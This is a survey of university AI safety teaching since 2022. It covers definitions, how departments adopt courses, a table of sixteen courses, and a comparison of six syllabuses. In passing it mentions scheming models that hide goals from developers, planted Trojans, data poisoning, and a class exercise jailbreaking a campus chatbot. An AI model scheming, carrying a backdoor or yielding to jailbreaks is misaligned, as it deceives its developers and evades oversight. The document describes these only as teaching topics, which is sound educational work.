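# AI safety in university courses, curricula and department priorities since 2022

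## What counts as an AI safety course, and what did universities teach before 2023?

AI safety is research and teaching on how to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether accidental or intentional. Researchers were publishing on the subject by the mid-2010s, but few universities offered a course on it until 2023. Since then, universities have opened graduate seminars and lecture courses, and a few have done more than add courses. How much has changed depends partly on how broadly "AI safety course" is defined, because broad and narrow definitions can give very different counts from the same catalogue. It also depends on how much a department commits when it schedules a course.

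### The main terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". Some of the five research problems it lists start with a wrong objective. For example, if designers reward a cleaning robot only for speed, it may knock over a vase in its path because its objective doesn't include the vase. The paper's definition excludes a criminal's use of a model to write malicious software, which most broader definitions include.

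AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a news site that wants informed readers may train its recommendation system to maximize clicks, because clicks are easy to count. The system may then promote outrage without malfunctioning, because the site gave it the wrong objective.

Robustness is how well a model keeps working correctly on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs. In the standard example, someone alters a photograph so slightly that a person would often miss the change, and an image classifier then mislabels it. Harini Kannan of Google Brain gave this example to students in *CS 521*, Stanford's AI safety seminar, in 2018. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A researcher might find the units in an image classifier that respond to a dog's floppy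 ears, switch them off, and check whether the classifier still labels the picture "dog".

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, spoke in the same Stanford seminar about tasks that have no simple short-term objective, such as making good policy. An official evaluating a model's plan for a pension system, for example, can't wait thirty years to see whether it works. Christiano also discussed ways of using AI to improve on human evaluations. A second model might look for errors in the plan and show them to the official.

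AI ethics is the study of fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) studied American syllabuses and found that instructors often taught bias through COMPAS, software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

### One course, several counts

In spring 2018 Chad DeChant taught *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* to computer science students at Columbia. The schedule Columbia published lists 27 sessions before the final student presentations, two of them under the heading of AI safety. One covered the paper by Amodei and colleagues and a method for a robot to work out its user's goals from the user's behaviour. The other covered formal methods, which means mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Four more sessions went to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the risks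 of machines far more capable than people, and one to explainability. Most of the remaining twenty dealt with law, unemployment, biased algorithms, weapons and whether robots could have rights. The course would be included in a count by title, but its safety content amounts to two sessions on a strict definition, seven if long-term risk and interpretability count, and nearly the whole term if ethics counts too.

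Official statistics can combine AI safety with other subjects. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reported that AI ethics made up an average of 14% of the curriculum in specialised AI programmes in the European Union in 2019–20. That category included courses on security, safety, accountability and explainability, so the share for safety alone cannot be calculated from it. European Commission researchers produced the figure by searching for keywords in programme descriptions, using a database that covers only English-language programmes.

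Engineers use yet another definition. Stanford's list of AI safety courses includes Principles of Robot Autonomy, Advanced Feedback Control Design, and State Estimation and Filtering. There is a decent case for including them, since a car that misjudges its position can kill people. Someone who uses "safety" to mean alignment would exclude all three.

Counting courses by title also misses safety material taught in general AI courses. The final spring 2021 lecture of CS188, UC Berkeley's introductory AI course, included the claim that the standard model of AI leads to loss of human control over increasingly intelligent systems. On the summary slide, the lecturer also rejected the labels: "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI".

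### How a university adopts a subject

A new subject usually enters a university through a course taught by one professor. It may stay at that level or gain more institutional support, and each further step commits more people for longer. These are the usual steps at North American research universities, from the weakest commitment to the strongest, though committees and their names vary by university.

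| Step | Who decides | What it costs the department |
|---|---|---|
| One-off special-topics seminar: a generic course number, with no promise of a repeat | The instructor, with the department chair's consent | One teaching slot for one term |
| Repeated seminar | The same people, afresh each time | The slot again, usually at the expense of something else the instructor could teach |
| Permanent listing: its own number in the catalogue | The department's curriculum committee, then often a committee of the wider faculty or school | A standing expectation that somebody will teach it, even after its founder leaves |
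| Course that satisfies a degree requirement, as one option among several | The department's committee, or a university committee for university-wide requirements | Seats on a predictable schedule, and fewer students in the rival options |
| Required course | The department's professors by vote, then the faculty or university | Seats and teaching assistants for every student in the degree, and the loss of whatever makes room for it |
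| Track: a named set of courses that a student can complete as a specialisation | The department's professors, often with approval from the school | Several courses a year, plus someone to advise the students |
| Degree | The university's senate or its equivalent, sometimes a state authority too | Admissions, administration and usually new professors |

At Berkeley, for example, a special-topics course became a permanent listing. The student blogger danieltakeshi (2016) described taking it with Anca Dragan in *Review of Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction (CS 294-115) at Berkeley*, when its number was still in the range Berkeley keeps for special topics. By June 2019 the course had become CS 287H.

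Stanford's computer science majors had to take a course in ethical reasoning as part of their general education. According to Stanford Magazine's *Time Out for Ethics* (2019), one option was CS181, Computers, Ethics, and Public Policy. This gave CS181 a firmer place in the curriculum than an ordinary elective, but students could meet the requirement with another course.

ABET, which accredits American computing degrees, requires accredited departments to produce students who understand professional, ethical, legal and social issues. Garrett and colleagues note that ABET lets universities decide how to do this, and that their practices vary. A department could therefore meet the requirement with a whole course or with a few lectures in another course.

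The steps near the top are only roughly in order. A department can assemble a track from courses it already teaches, which may take fewer resources than adding one required course with several hundred seats.

### Ethics courses and technical seminars

Before 2023, ethics was the most established of these subjects in university teaching, but its position was still modest. The AI Index team surveyed 73 universities, and 18 responded, most of them well known. Seven of the 18 had a stand-alone course on AI ethics in 2019–20, in computer science or another department. By comparison, the same 18 reported a total of 207 undergraduate courses on building or deploying AI models that year, more than eleven per university and up from 102 in 2016–17. Only about a quarter of the universities surveyed responded, so these figures can't represent universities in general. The AI Index chapter is also inconsistent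 about the number of respondents, giving it as 16 in one place and 18 in others.

Those ethics courses overlapped only slightly with AI safety in the strict sense. Garrett and colleagues analysed 31 of them from 22 American universities. Bias appeared in 87% of the syllabuses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. The category "future of AI", which included superintelligence, appeared in 26%. Philosophy and morality appeared in 45%, but that category covered human responsibility and the meaning of life as well as existential threats from AI, so neither percentage measures how many courses taught about losing control of AI systems. The researchers do not claim that their sample is representative. Many of the syllabuses came from a crowdsourced list, which probably favours instructors who are active on social media.

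The subject was even rarer in technical courses. Garrett and colleagues draw on an earlier review, by Jeffrey Saltz and others, of nearly 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at leading American departments. Only 12% of the technical courses mentioned any ethics-related topic, even though the reviewers leaned towards inclusion. When Garrett and colleagues looked at 20 technical courses that did mention one, most left it to the last two classes. One instructor listed ethics as a discussion topic "if time allows". A syllabus can understate what is taught in class, but it shows which topics the instructor thought worth listing.

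Students encountered technical material closer to safety in seminars on what computer scientists often call trustworthy machine learning, which covers robustness, privacy and verification. Stanford's CS 521, taught by Dorsa Sadigh, is a fairly typical example despite its title, "Seminar on AI Safety". An outside speaker came each week, and students had to attend six of eight talks for credit. An engineering director from Lyft discussed self-driving cars. A Toyota scientist explained how to search a vehicle's control system for behaviour that breaks its requirements. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley showed drones that improve by learning while a controller keeps them within limits known to be safe. Of the eight talks that went ahead, only Christiano's was directly about alignment. Another, by a justice of the California Supreme Court, was about regulating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a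 single system able to act competently across a broad range of domains.

### The few courses on safety itself

DeChant's course at Columbia and Sadigh's at Stanford both ran in spring 2018. Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), taught a related graduate course there in spring 2020 with professors of economics and philosophy. CHAI (2022) describes the course's subject as decision making on behalf of many people, which becomes an alignment problem when a machine serves users whose wishes conflict.

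Students elsewhere mostly had to put together their own education. In *AI safety syllabus*, a study guide on the 80,000 Hours careers website, Leike (2016) pointed them to ordinary subjects: machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, game theory and logic. He advised doctoral students to gain expertise in a standard field first and turn to safety later, perhaps in their last year or two. Some student groups ran non-credit reading groups.

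*About This Course* (2024), written by an instructor introducing a graduate course on alignment in winter 2024, gives the lowest estimate of how many regular courses existed by the end of 2022. To the instructor's knowledge, this was the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and all but one of the others were less than six months old. By that count, only one course predates the summer of 2023. The Columbia and Stanford courses don't contradict this, since neither was mainly about alignment. But the count is based on one person's knowledge of a scattered field, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

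### Introduction to ML Safety

The most complete teaching material of the period came from outside any department. On 6 August 2022, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) presented a free online course for people who already knew some machine learning (ML). Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley-trained researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the course over eight months.

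Existing introductions to AI safety were mostly reading lists, and most assumed that readers already took the idea of human extinction through AI seriously. Hendrycks wanted to reach machine learning researchers who did not, as well as undergraduates about to start research. So he structured the course like a university class, with lectures, readings, written assignments and programming exercises, and left out safety research that had no experimental machine learning component. Professors were free to teach from it.

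The course had seven parts. It began with a review of deep learning, then covered hazard analysis, which applies lessons from older safety-critical industries to AI. In the robustness part, students programmed attacks on models and defences against them. In the monitoring part, they wrote code to detect anomalous inputs and Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The alignment part included an exercise in using transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements. The systemic safety part covered ways AI could help the people around it, such as forecasting and defence against cyberattacks. The last part covered existential risk, and the final assignment encouraged students to weigh the arguments for themselves. One early reviewer thought this part relied too much on quotations from famous people and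 engaged too little with the arguments.

Much of the material on robustness and monitoring would have fitted into a seminar on trustworthy machine learning. The main difference was the reason for teaching it, since Hendrycks tied each topic to catastrophic risk. On its own, the course did not meet any of the steps of adoption, because no department had to approve it, staff it or give credit for it. Participants in a summer programme tried it out in 2022, and the organisers planned versions at some universities that autumn. An eight-week online run followed between February and April 2023. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023) listed weekly readings, lecture videos, homework and coding tasks for that run.

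### Why the line falls at ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Students and professors in any department could then try a general-purpose AI system, and questions about how such systems might go wrong became much less hypothetical. Universities fix their timetables months ahead, so an instructor who designed a course in response could hardly have taught it before 2023. Princeton's seminar on AI safety and alignment, which Hazan dates to autumn 2023 in *Teaching*, is consistent with that delay. The timing alone can't establish that ChatGPT caused the new courses, and Hendrycks had announced his course almost four months before ChatGPT's release.

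## Which universities have opened AI safety courses since 2022?

Since ChatGPT's release, at least fourteen universities have scheduled courses on AI safety or alignment, sixteen in total. The count covers courses with an identifiable instructor, a timetable for a particular term, and "safety" or "alignment" in the title. It also includes a course at IIT Kharagpur, in India, that has neither word in its title, because the course description opens with a definition of AI safety. It excludes student-led courses, reading groups and courses on AI ethics or "trustworthy AI". The true number is higher, since several courses that almost certainly ran meet only two of the three criteria.

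### The first courses, 2023 to early 2025

In autumn 2023, the University of Utah scheduled *Human-AI Alignment* (Brown, 2023), a three-credit course on getting AI systems to do what people want. Hazan's Princeton seminar that autumn, *AI Safety & Alignment*, was intended for graduate students but admitted undergraduates with the necessary machine learning background.

The course number of Hazan's seminar is uncertain. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper on teaching AI safety in Japan, cites it as COS 597Q, but the seminar's web address contains 598. The date is more certain. In mid-2025, Boaz Barak of Harvard asked readers of the forum LessWrong what an AI safety course should cover (*Call for suggestions*, 2025), and Hazan replied that he had taught his own course two years earlier.

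Hazan also mentioned a similar course by Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto. Grosse probably taught it in winter 2024, but the table below omits it because no dated timetable lists him. He was probably also the instructor who counted five alignment courses that winter. His count included three other new courses. Princeton and Utah can account for at most two of them, so if he was right, the table is missing at least one course from 2023.

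Stanford's CS120 ran in autumn 2024. Stanford's schedule (2024) lists the main lecturer only as "Max", but a reply to Barak gives the full name, Max Lamparth. Peter Henderson then taught COS 598A at Princeton in spring 2025. Hazan called it a newer version of his own seminar, and *AI Safety & Alignment* (Henderson, 2025) kept the seminar's title, several of its opening questions and much of its reading on reward design. The table lists the two Princeton versions separately, though they could be counted as one course that changed instructors.

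### Autumn 2025 and after

Seven of the sixteen courses first appear in autumn 2025. Harvard's, the best documented, had thirteen planned weekly lectures (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety*). UC San Diego's ten-week data science course met twice a week from 30 September (Wang, 2025, *Safety in Generative AI*). Oxford's course ran for five days, 13 to 17 October, with morning lectures for any Oxford student and afternoon labs reserved for doctoral students at AIMS, one of the university's doctoral training centres (Barez, 2025, *AI Safety and Alignment*).

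The other four courses are less well known. Amherst College's *Neural Safety Net* (2025) teaches undergraduates at the Massachusetts liberal arts college how to specify safety mathematically and verify it. Nearby, UMass Amherst ran *AI Safety, Privacy, Security* (2025), a one-credit Monday seminar with outside speakers. At NYU Shanghai, Shen's *Human-AI Alignment* (2025) began on 1 September. At Saarland University in Germany, Du's *LLM safety* (2025) scheduled a weekly discussion of research on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

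Five more courses appeared in 2026, including one at IIT Kharagpur with its first lecture scheduled for 5 January (IIT Kharagpur, 2026). The same winter, UC Santa Barbara's College of Creative Studies listed *AI Alignment* (UC Santa Barbara, 2026). UMass Amherst added a three-credit course that began on 30 January (Niekum, *AI Alignment*, 2026). In April, the University of Tübingen followed with a lecture course for master's students (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, *AI Safety*, 2026).

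The most recent course is *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), from the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. It has a University of Toronto course number but takes place at the institute and over Zoom. Students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities attend free.

In the table, "first confirmed term" is the earliest term for which there is evidence that the course ran, though it may have run before then. Where a university doesn't state a course's level or standing, the entry is inferred from the usual meaning of the university's course numbers and is marked as inferred.

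| University | Course | Instructor and stated rank | First confirmed term | Level | Confirmed runs | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | COS 597Q or 598, AI Safety & Alignment | Elad Hazan, professor | Autumn 2023 | Graduate, open to undergraduates | 1 | Special topics, by number |
| Utah | CS 6960, Human-AI Alignment | Daniel Brown, rank not given | Autumn 2023 | Graduate, by number | 1 | Special topics, by number |
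| Stanford | CS120, Introduction to AI Safety | Max Lamparth, rank not given | Autumn 2024 | Undergraduate | 1 | Own number |
| Princeton | COS 598A, AI Safety & Alignment | Peter Henderson, professor | Spring 2025 | Graduate | 1 | Special topics, by number |
| Amherst College | COSC 227, Neural Safety Net | Andrew Wu, rank not given | Autumn 2025 | Undergraduate | 1 | Own number |
| Harvard | CS 2881R, AI Safety | Boaz Barak, part-time Catalyst Professor | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, about half undergraduates | 1 | Special topics |
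| NYU Shanghai | CSCI-SHU 205, Human-AI Alignment | Hua Shen, assistant professor | Autumn 2025 | Not stated | 1 | Special topics |
| Oxford | AI Safety and Alignment, no number given | Fazl Barez, rank not given | October 2025 | Doctoral, lectures open to all students | 1 | Module for one doctoral centre |
| Saarland | LLM safety, no number given | Yupei Du, rank not given | Winter 2025–26 | Not stated | 1 | Seminar |
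| UC San Diego | DSC 291, Safety in Generative AI | Yu-Xiang Wang, professor | Autumn 2025 | Graduate, by number | 1 | Special topics, by number |
| UMass Amherst | CS 692PA, AI Safety, Privacy, Security | Eugene Bagdasarian, Brian Levine and Amir Houmansadr, ranks not given | Autumn 2025 | Graduate | 1 | One-credit seminar |
| IIT Kharagpur | AI safety, no title or number given | Two computer scientists, identifiable by e-mail address | Spring 2026 | Not stated | 1 | Not stated |
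| UC Santa Barbara | CMPTGCS 130A, AI Alignment | Galen Pogoncheff, rank not given | Winter 2026 | Undergraduate, by number | 1 | Not stated |
| UMass Amherst | CS 690S, AI Alignment | Scott Niekum, professor | Spring 2026 | Graduate | 2 | Provisional number |
| Tübingen | ML-4xxx, AI Safety | Abdelnabi and colleagues, ranks not given | Summer 2026 | Master's | 1 | Number not yet assigned |
| Toronto, with the Fields Institute | MAT1510, Mathematics for AI Safety | Yevgeny Liokumovich, professor | Autumn 2026 | Graduate | 1 | Not stated |

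### Who takes the courses and who teaches them

Ten of the sixteen courses are graduate-level, three are for undergraduates, and the level of the other three is unclear. Graduate courses can include undergraduates. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by one of Barak's teaching assistants, puts the class at about 70 people, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates. UMass Amherst restricts both of its courses to graduate students in computer science, while Stanford let matriculated students from any field audit CS120 if there was room.

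Classes are small enough for a single room, and none of the sixteen courses is as big as a large introductory computer science course. Harvard's course enrolled 65 students, according to its official evaluation (Harvard, 2025), and Toronto's is capped at 60.

It is hard to tell whether instructors are mostly junior or senior. Nine of the sixteen rows list no rank, and five more list only "professor", which at a North American university can mean anyone from a new assistant professor to the holder of a named chair. Only two rows list exact titles, too few to establish a pattern. Shen is an assistant professor, and Barak holds his Catalyst Professorship part-time alongside a part-time post at OpenAI, as he explains in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*.

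Some instructors were already known for work in another field. Barak's background is in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve, and he has written a textbook on it. Liokumovich's course has a mathematics course number.

Thirteen of the sixteen courses in the table depend on a single instructor, and only Tübingen, IIT Kharagpur and the UMass seminar share the work. When Barak asked for suggestions, he warned readers that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material. Using his own probably makes the course livelier, but a colleague who inherited it might well start again. Princeton is the only place where a second professor demonstrably took over much of what the first had built.

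### Have the courses lasted?

Niekum's course is the only one in the table confirmed to run a second time under the same number and instructor. He taught CS 690S in spring 2026, and UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment* (2026) lists it again for that autumn, on different days and with some seats reserved for incoming graduate students.

The lack of other repeats is only weak evidence that universities are dropping the subject. Twelve of the sixteen courses first appear in autumn 2025 or later, so even if they run yearly, they could have run at most twice. The courses at Harvard, UC San Diego and Oxford are the most informative because they would be due again in autumn 2026 if they run yearly, but it is not yet clear whether any of them has a second run. A search in early October 2026 found no courses listed for spring 2027, but many departments publish their spring timetables later in the autumn.

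Most of these courses are also at an early stage of adoption and are listed as topics courses. Harvard advertised its course as AI Safety, but the official title is "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", and NYU Shanghai lists Shen's course under "Topics in Computer Science". The courses at Princeton, Utah and UC San Diego also have topics numbers. Such numbers do suit a field whose content changes every year. Stanford's CS120 and Amherst's COSC 227 have numbers without a topics label, so they are the most likely in the table to be permanent, though the numbers don't prove that a committee expects either course to outlast its instructor.

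UMass Amherst provides the clearest example of a course being promoted to its own number. Bagdasarian, who also co-taught the one-credit safety seminar, used to teach CS 690F, which had become COMPSCI 684 by autumn 2026 (UMass Amherst, *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, 2026). The course covers attacks on AI models, as well as privacy, security, societal and environmental risks. Niekum's alignment course still has a 690-series number. The department therefore gave its own number to a course that overlaps heavily with AI safety but doesn't have "safety" in its title. One case can't show that departments prefer such titles, and the numbers may differ only because one course is older.

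### Courses just outside the table

Some of the best-established courses, especially in China, don't meet the criteria for inclusion. At Peking University, Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach Large Language Models and Alignment to senior undergraduates and graduate students. Yang is an assistant professor, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*. In an entry dated August 2024, Zhu lists the class as an autumn course with its own codes and adds that Tsinghua University cross-lists it. It therefore looks closer to a permanent listing than almost anything in the table, and it is excluded only because Zhu's entry has no timetable for a particular term.

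*人工智能安全与对抗* (Lin [蔺], 2025) lists an undergraduate course at Xi'an Jiaotong University for spring of the 2024–25 academic year, and Lin's later entry (2025) lists it again for the following spring. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and the rest of the title refers to adversarial contests, so the course may be about defending AI systems from attackers. Anyone counting Chinese AI safety courses has to judge each one individually, ideally from its syllabus.

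Beijing also hosted a short course over ten days in April 2025. BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) consisted of five lectures by Alexey Zaytsev. A college at Tsinghua posted the same lectures on its own site as Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), so the two listings describe one course. BIMSA is a mathematics research institute, not a university, and neither listing mentions credit.

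In Japan, Tan and colleagues ran a seven-week graduate elective at Shibaura Institute of Technology in 2024. It had 35 students and involved no programming. They describe the course in detail but don't give its number or term. They developed it because they found that courses in Japanese catalogues mostly covered ethics and AI literacy, with less practice in testing systems for failures.

Germany appears to have the most activity in continental Europe, much of it in seminars. The University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (winter 2025–26) was organised around Dan Hendrycks's textbook, with roughly one session per chapter. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar* (2025) offered 20 places to master's and senior bachelor's students. The University of Oldenburg's *Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety* required each student to prepare a lecture of up to two hours. These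 three are outside the count because their instructors are unconfirmed, as is the term of the Oldenburg course.

All the known courses in Canada are at the University of Toronto. Australia has no confirmed course with AI safety in its title. The nearest matches are UNSW's *Trustworthy AI for Cyber Security* (2026), an undergraduate course in Canberra, and Adelaide University's *Ethics, Privacy and Security in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a postgraduate course. This is weak evidence that Australia has no such course, because a seminar listed under a generic course number would be as hard to find there as in the United States.

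### Why no complete count exists

There is no central register of university courses. Outsiders can search many university catalogues only by course number or department, and syllabuses often require a student login. Tan and colleagues describe their survey of publicly available syllabuses from several countries as "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Of the six offerings they list outside Japan, only Stanford's and Princeton's would meet the criteria used here. The others are a student-led course at Berkeley, a trustworthy AI course at Carnegie Mellon, MIT's ethics teaching, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses outside universities.

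Generic listings make some courses hard to find even in open catalogues. Northwestern lists *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, taught by Edith Elkind, as Special Topics in Computer Science, 496-0-12, and the overview refers students to the department for more information. The subject appears only on a separate topic line, so a search of course titles would miss it. A search of last year's catalogue would also miss next year's course, because the same number may go to a different topic.

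Counting courses by title can both miss relevant courses and include irrelevant ones. At Duisburg-Essen, the description of Dmitrienko's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists safety along with security, robustness and privacy. The course has three weekly exercise groups, which suggests that it may reach more students than many of the seminars in the table. A course at ETH Zurich spends several weeks on attacks, provable defences and the evaluation of language models, and has recorded lectures from 2024 and 2025. Neither course is in the count. But adding every course on trustworthy AI would be a mistake, because the label also covers courses such as Pless's *Trustworthy AI* (2026), whose possible topics include misinformation, intellectual property and bias.

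The word "alignment" is also an unreliable guide to a course's content. Hong Kong Baptist University's *AI Alignment and Data Governance* is mainly about data equity, algorithmic bias and how governments and companies manage data. "Safety" can mean keeping a robot from hitting things. The graduate seminar *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2025) starts with that problem but goes on to wider questions, such as whether a robot detects its own uncertainty about a task.

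Some listings may not be for real courses. *AI Safety Seminar* (2025) has a course number, a room, office hours and a plausible schedule of papers, but its instructor is listed as "[Your Name]". The page is on the same personal website as Du's genuine seminar at Saarland and is presumably an unused template. It also credits *Towards Monosemanticity*, a well-known interpretability paper, to a different first author from the one on Henderson's reading list. A program that collected pages by keyword would probably have counted it as a course.

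Even a course with a genuine timetable may not have been taught. Harvard's course took place, since 44 students filled in evaluations afterwards, but most of the others have no such confirmation. Catalogue entries can stay up after a department cancels a class. Singapore Management University's catalogue lists a course on assessing and reducing the safety risks of AI systems, with learning outcomes but no confirmed term or instructor, so it is unclear whether anyone has taught it.

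### What a list from public web pages gets wrong

A list compiled this way over-represents courses with public websites. Half of the sixteen courses have a personal, laboratory or Google-hosted site, which makes them much easier to find than courses run entirely through a university's internal system. The list also over-represents places with open catalogues. Three of the sixteen courses are in the small town of Amherst, Massachusetts, surely in part because its colleges share a public course listing with others nearby.

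Computer scientists dominate the list, partly because of where people look for courses. One reply to Barak's request came from somebody who had been teaching AI safety in a philosophy department "for the past couple of years", longer than most of the courses in the table have existed. Courses taught by people outside the community that reads LessWrong are also easy to miss, because its members tend to know of and link to one another's courses. Toronto's reading list for autumn 2026, for instance, points students to lecture notes by Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell. Levine's course is also called Mathematics for AI Safety, but its date is unconfirmed, so it isn't in the count either. Searching in English makes courses in China, Japan and continental Europe even more likely to be missed.

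The table's most important distortion is that it exaggerates growth. It lists twelve courses from the last academic year or so and only four from the two years before, but instructors reuse their course sites and universities take down old timetables, so a course that ran once in 2023 is much more likely to have disappeared from the web than one from last spring. A repeated course can also look new if its instructor has overwritten last year's schedule. Some of the growth must still be real, because several of the newer courses are at universities with no earlier one on record.

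## What do the courses teach, and what do they leave out?

Courses with nearly the same title can teach quite different things. Six syllabuses from 2024 to 2026 all cover attacks on models and training from human feedback, and five of them cover interpretability. But three have no session on governance, three have no session on the arguments for catastrophic risk, and none has a session devoted to fairness.

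### Six syllabuses, session by session

The six courses are Stanford's CS120, Princeton's COS 598A (2025), Harvard's CS 2881R (2025), UC San Diego's DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (2025), IIT Kharagpur's course, and Toronto's Mathematics for AI Safety, which the Fields Institute hosts. Toronto's winter 2024 alignment course isn't included because its description only divides the term into two rough halves.

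Each session counts once, under the category given in its title or stated topic. A session with two topics is counted under the first. If the title or topic is too general to place, as with Toronto's "LLM training stages", the session is categorized by the details listed under it. Student project presentations, quizzes and a Stanford guest session with no announced topic are not counted. IIT Kharagpur lists 17 topics without dates, so each topic counts as a session.

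Some of the categories are broad. Training from human feedback includes later methods in which another model or an automatic check supplies the feedback. Robustness includes data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Catastrophic-risk arguments include scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers', and forecasts of AI capability. Governance covers the rules that governments and companies set, along with economic and military effects. "Other" holds introductions and anything that fits nowhere else.

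| Category | Stanford 2024 | Princeton 2025 | Harvard 2025 | UC San Diego 2025 | IIT Kharagpur 2026 | Toronto 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model foundations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Training from human feedback | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness and attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
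| Catastrophic-risk arguments | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Sessions counted | 18 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 10 |

The numbers are easier to compare within a course than between courses, because the unit differs. A lecture at UC San Diego lasts 80 minutes, Princeton's and Harvard's weekly sessions last nearly three hours, and each entry for Toronto covers a whole week.

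Some placements are debatable, and another coder would probably change the counts in a few cells by one. Stanford's guest session on "Efficient Alignment and Evaluation for the Language Models" counts as human feedback, but the speaker may have spent most of it on evaluation. Toronto's first week covers scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, along with forecasts and the automation of AI research. It counts under catastrophic risk because the description presents capabilities as the source of the risks. Harvard's "Capabilities vs. Safety" also counts under catastrophic risk because Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he would move his material on catastrophic risks to that date.

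Students may also have met a topic in a course that has no session on it. Princeton has no session on catastrophic-risk arguments, but its reading list for the week on reward design includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about models that acquire goals of their own during training. Harvard has no session on evaluation, but Barak planned a small student experiment for most lectures, and several were evaluations. The fourth week's experiment was meant to test how well models follow a written specification of their behaviour in different subject areas.

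### What fills the rest of the term

The courses differ first in how much they assume students already know. Barak expected his students to be able to train a basic neural network, so he could skip the introduction. Wang spent five of his sixteen lectures at UC San Diego on how models work, starting with a refresher on deep learning and then covering pretraining, image generators and agents (models that take actions with software tools).

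Wang then spent four lectures on attacks. Students wrote an attack on an image classifier in class and tried to jailbreak TritonGPT, that is, to get it to do things it should refuse. Three more lectures covered watermarking. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. The model slightly favours some words according to a secret key, and someone with the key can later test whether a passage uses those words more often than expected. The course has no lecture on interpretability or scalable oversight.

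At IIT Kharagpur, the large "other" row comes mainly from techniques for altering a finished model, such as task vectors and machine unlearning. To use a task vector, a researcher trains a copy of the model on, say, abusive text, works out how its internal numbers changed, and subtracts that change from the original, which should make the original less abusive. Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge. The instructors' description of AI safety includes developing norms and policies, but none of their 17 topics is about policy.

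Harvard's course is close to the opposite, with seven of its twelve counted sessions on governance or catastrophic risk. These include one on content policies, one on military uses and surveillance, and one on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. In *Call for suggestions*, Barak had said he intended 80% of the course to be technical. By this coding the lectures fell short of that, since a third of them are on governance alone. A few weeks into the term, Barak was unsure about the balance and worried that students learn less when the lectures get too philosophical. He also conceded that the course, which he called a "tasting menu", was too broad to go deep into any topic, though he wasn't sure he wanted to change that.

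Some topics that Barak planned to include are hard to find in the final schedule. He wanted lessons from aviation, drug safety, nuclear arms control and software security. Of these, only software security clearly appears, in a lecture that compared attacks on language models with older attacks on computer programs. Bias was on his list of ways AI could go wrong, but no session title mentions it.

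Some courses with "alignment" in the title come from an older tradition, in which robots learn what people want by watching or asking them. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* covers preference learning, algorithmic teaching and reinforcement learning with a person in the loop. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* starts from similar methods, such as behavioural cloning (copying a demonstrator's actions), and extends to interpretability and scalable oversight. Its instructor, Niekum, avoids committing the course to one definition of alignment, which lets him teach robotics and language models together.

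### Reasons for leaving things out

Hazan called fairness an important topic but left it out of Princeton's first seminar because other Princeton courses already taught it. One of them is *COS 350*, on the ethics of computing, where Arvind Narayanan followed the introductory lecture with a module on fairness and machine learning.

Governance is also taught in separate courses. One reply to Barak's request for suggestions recommended Henderson's Princeton course on AI, law and public policy, which undergraduates took in autumn 2024. Stanford lists an AI governance course under law, computer science, communication and political science. One of its four instructors, Anka Reuel, also gave the only governance lecture in CS120. A university may therefore teach topics that its safety course omits. The omissions still matter for a student who takes only one such course, and they probably affect how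 students define the field.

Much of the material for the University of Toronto's winter 2024 course, listed as CSC2547 on the university's *Past Courses* page, had never been organised for teaching. Students presented papers on robustness and interpretability, which had a solid published literature. The instructor lectured on topics whose main ideas were scattered across the internet, in forms that newcomers would struggle to understand or judge. According to the course description (University of Toronto, 2024), most of these topics had never been part of such a course.

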